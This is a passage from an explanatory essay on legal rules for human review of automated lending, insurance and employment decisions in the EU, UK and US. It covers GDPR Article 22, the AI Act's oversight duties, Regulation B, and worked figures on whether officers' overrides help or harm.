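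Even where the right is available, the text sets no deadline for the review and does not specify that the reviewer must have the power to approve the loan. If a bank assigned these requests to front-desk staff like those in HIIG's study, who must refuse every red file, the applicant would speak to a person but have no realistic chance of a different answer. Lenders must document the information behind each assessment, but they don't have to record how many reviews changed a decision or how those loans turned out.

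### Decisions that only look human

For mortgages and most automated decisions outside lending, Europeans rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

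The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee click "confirm" on every result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor Schufa score. Schufa argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Schufa could avoid Article 22 because it doesn't lend, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

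Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as a test of what actually determines the outcome, so a decision can count as automated even when an employee has full formal power to depart from the score. This is a better test of authority than an organisation chart, but it is hard to apply. If officers approve 1 in 100 applicants with low scores, they may be copying the score, or the score may be right 99 times in 100. A bank could encourage its officers to override more often to prove they are independent, but with an accurate model that would probably do harm.

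An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

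Such an explanation could make a review much more useful. If the bank tells the couple that they would have passed with twice the income, they know to send the contracts showing when that income resumes. The reviewer then has evidence that wasn't in the file the model assessed.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided they inform that person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't set a minimum time for a review or require evidence that reviews correct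 errors.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

The GDPR gives affected people a right to human intervention, while the EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and some public services. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

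Langer and colleagues reproduce the article in full. The table applies its five main duties to a loan officer.

| What the provider must enable the person to do | How it could help a loan officer | What it leaves unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | She learns which applicants the model tends to misjudge | Nobody knows the model's errors on applicants the bank refused |
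| Remain aware of automation bias | She may check a refusal before accepting it | Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 62 means | Many explanations in experiments did not improve decisions |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve the couple | When an override is justified |
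| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt scoring if the data feed breaks | Which employee may do this |

A separate rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

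These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, so a refused borrower can't yet rely on Article 14. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

#### Who has to prevent automation bias

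The provider can control the screen and the instructions, but not how many files the bank puts in an officer's queue. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that workload, fatigue and accountability all affect automation bias. The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, has most of the control over these factors. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This secures the overseers' authority more firmly than the consumer credit directive does. "Support" could include enough time per file, but the Act gives no figure.

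A provider might also address awareness of automation bias only by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Experimental evidence supports them: professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI about as often as a fair one despite a warning.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret this as a choice to tolerate wrong overrides more readily than wrong acceptances. A provider could respond by designing a system that encourages people to override. The system would look compliant, but the extra mistakes would harm the bank and its applicants.

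#### Proving a breach

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because careful officers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the review, such as by checking time stamps. If an officer confirmed 200 refusals in four seconds each, the record would show that she didn't read the files, but not which refusals were wrong.

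People may not agree on what makes a decision wrong when the concern is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which the provider treats a selection rate for one group below 80 per cent of another's as a sign of unfairness. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent and the system flags the result. An overseer could still reasonably judge the choice fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. A court would struggle to say whether she caught an error, missed one or found none.

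Compliance with the AI Act also doesn't settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the test in the Schufa ruling is based on the whole lending process rather than on the overseer's training and powers.

### Reasons without a reviewer in American lending

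American federal law entitles a refused borrower to reasons, but there is no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains that when a lender must state reasons, it has to give the specific principal ones, whatever technology it used. The lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

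The rule applies equally to high-side overrides, in which an officer refuses someone the model approved. The officer must give the reasons she relied on, which makes it harder to hide a dislike of the applicant behind a score. A refused couple who learn that their current income was the problem can send better evidence, but the lender doesn't have to read it as part of a review.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep most consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. The rule covers refused applications, whereas the Chinese lender had to delete them. A researcher could use these files to find out whom officers turned away, but not whether those people would have repaid.

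#### What happened to the rule on tracking overrides

American supervisors used to expect more measurement from banks. In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to record the reasons for overrides and analyse how those overrides performed. They warned that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision (reproduced in FDIC 2024).

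Overrides that consistently improve results are much better evidence than a high override rate, because they show that the officers have information that the model lacks. Even then, revising the model won't help if that information is soft information.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC, does not mention overrides. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps only the general idea behind the old rule, which is that banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and consider revising the model if it is persistently inaccurate. Banks should also test expert judgment against outcomes where a model's design relies heavily on that judgment. A bank could apply these principles to its officers'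 overrides, but the guidance no longer explicitly expects it to.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that drafts credit memos, and it may not cover a set of fixed if-then lending rules. Legal 500 nevertheless advises lenders to ask whether a person can override each tool and whether anyone tracks those overrides.

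### American states on insurance claims, dismissals and loans

Several states have gone further than federal law by requiring a person to make or review certain decisions. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, taking into account the patient's medical history and circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials personally, using independent medical judgment.

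These laws give a qualified person both authority and relevant information, but they set no minimum time for reading a case. An insurer could still ask a doctor to sign 400 denials in a four-hour shift, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The laws would probably not have helped Gene Lokken's family either, because the nH Predict dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, a federal programme of private insurance plans for older Americans, and federal law displaces most state rules on those plans.

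California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, but the governor vetoed it. The state's privacy regulator has since adopted narrower rules for significant decisions, including dismissals, that a business makes without human involvement. The business must usually let the person opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply to existing uses of automated decision-making from 1 January 2027.

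California's rules define human involvement unusually clearly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who only clicks "confirm" would not qualify. The rules have limited reach in lending, however, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

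Colorado's SB 26-189 covers lending. From 1 January 2027, it will give individuals rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review when automated technology contributes to important decisions about them, subject to some limits, according to Legal 500. The right to correct data could be as valuable as the review, since a reviewer may not need to override a model that has the applicant's correct income.

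The table compares what the main rules secure for a reviewer.

| Rule | Authority to change the result | Time to review | Information beyond the score | Measurement of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU consumer credit directive | Implied by the right to a review | No | Consumer's explanation and evidence | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, according to the regulators' guidelines | No | Person's own view | No |
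| UK data act | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | No | Person's representations | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Only through "necessary support" | The system's limitations | Implied by "effective", with no set method |
| Regulation B | No reviewer required | No | None for a reviewer | Records kept, but no test |
| SR 26-2 | No | No | The model's limitations | Model outcomes, not overrides |
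| California's insurance law | Yes | No minimum | Patient's medical history | Periodic review of the tool |
| California's privacy rules | Yes | No | Other relevant information | No |

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies before most of these laws were written, and he anticipated the gaps in the table. He sorted the policies into those that restricted solely automated decisions, those that emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and those that required "meaningful" human involvement. He objected that an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial human check, and that discretion doesn't help if officials override the wrong cases. He also found little evidence that explanations and other common elements of meaningful involvement make people better at spotting errors.

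His larger argument is that when governments adopt such policies anyway, the policies can justify the use of bad tools and shield the people who chose them from blame. Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud, and it answers critics by promising that a caseworker will check every flag. If the caseworker can't tell the wrong flags from the right ones, the promise makes the tool acceptable without making it safer. When a wrongful accusation comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who confirmed it.

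Parts of this pattern appear in the cases already described. Michigan's staff took part in thousands of wrongful fraud findings, and UnitedHealthcare has answered the nH Predict lawsuit by saying that medical directors make every coverage decision. If the plaintiffs are right about the pressure to agree, those directors may have done little more than sign the refusals.

But Green's argument has two weak points. His premise that people can't do the job is too broad, given later evidence that suppliers with private knowledge of their customers reduced late payments and evaluators at an Asian microlender reduced defaults. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems also depends on what would have happened without the rules. An agency might have rejected the tool, or used it with no reviewer, as Michigan did for nearly two years. A survey of policy texts can't show which is more likely.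 His argument still holds if some reviewers succeed, however, as long as the law accepts a reviewer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that she is one. Most of the rules in the table do this.

### Checking the reviewers

Johann Laux argued in a 2023 article, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, that institutions can be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail. Democracies already treat officeholders this way, through limited terms, shared decisions, duties to give reasons, and courts that can hear complaints. Laux proposed applying similar principles to people who oversee AI. A bank might rotate its reviewers, have a second officer decide some cases independently, and publish how often complaints succeed.

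The details matter a great deal when people share a decision. Suppose the loan officer who catches 60 per cent of a model's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its right decisions works with a colleague who has the same rates. Their mistakes are independent, and the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases.

| Who must agree to an override | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Net change in correct decisions |
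| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer working alone | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 |
| Either of two officers | 42 | 92.6 | −50.6 |
| Both officers | 18 | 2.4 | +15.6 |

Requiring both officers to agree before overriding makes review useful instead of harmful, because they rarely make the same false override by chance. Letting either officer override alone makes review more harmful. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches allows this, since either person can block action by refusing to confirm the match. With these rates, the second check is worthwhile only if acting on a false match does almost four times as much harm as discarding a true one, which is plausible if a false match leads to an arrest.

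Two officers who read the same credit file will often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of requiring them to agree. Laux's checks also add work, and a second officer who trusts the first may sign without reviewing the file. His proposals make oversight more likely to work, but a bank or an agency still has to find out whether it does.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review that justification. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a human reviewer counts as a safeguard until something goes wrong.

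An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, also argued for randomised trials. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article recommended making such trials part of the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. It argued that if reviewers couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy it in that form. The final Act contains no such requirement, and providers of credit-scoring systems generally carry out the assessment themselves.

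Langer and colleagues describe a possible test of oversight in which people monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them. But small firms may lack the expertise to run such a test, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

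A quick test is not enough to tell whether officers' overrides do more good than harm. If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an officer who catches 60 per cent of its errors helps only if she overturns fewer than about 3.2 per cent of its right decisions. Suppose a bank gives its officers 100 old files that the model got right, and they overturn 5. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above or below 3.2 per cent. With 1,000 such files and 50 false overrides, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, and the bank can be fairly confident that its officers do net harm. It can pool files from many officers to reach that number, but it then learns about the group rather than any one officer.

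The provider could not run this test for the bank, because the result depends on the bank's workload, incentives and staff. A legal duty to test would therefore have to fall at least partly on lenders, unlike the Act's pre-market assessment, which is the provider's responsibility.

Old files also leave out the people the bank refused. To learn about them, a lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays. In the EU, the trial would have to comply with the rule that a lender may grant credit only when repayment is likely. An applicant with a 15 per cent chance of default is likely to repay in the ordinary sense, but a bank that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would refuse her. The directive's article on creditworthiness doesn't define "likely", so a lender would be wise to ask its supervisor before running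 the trial.
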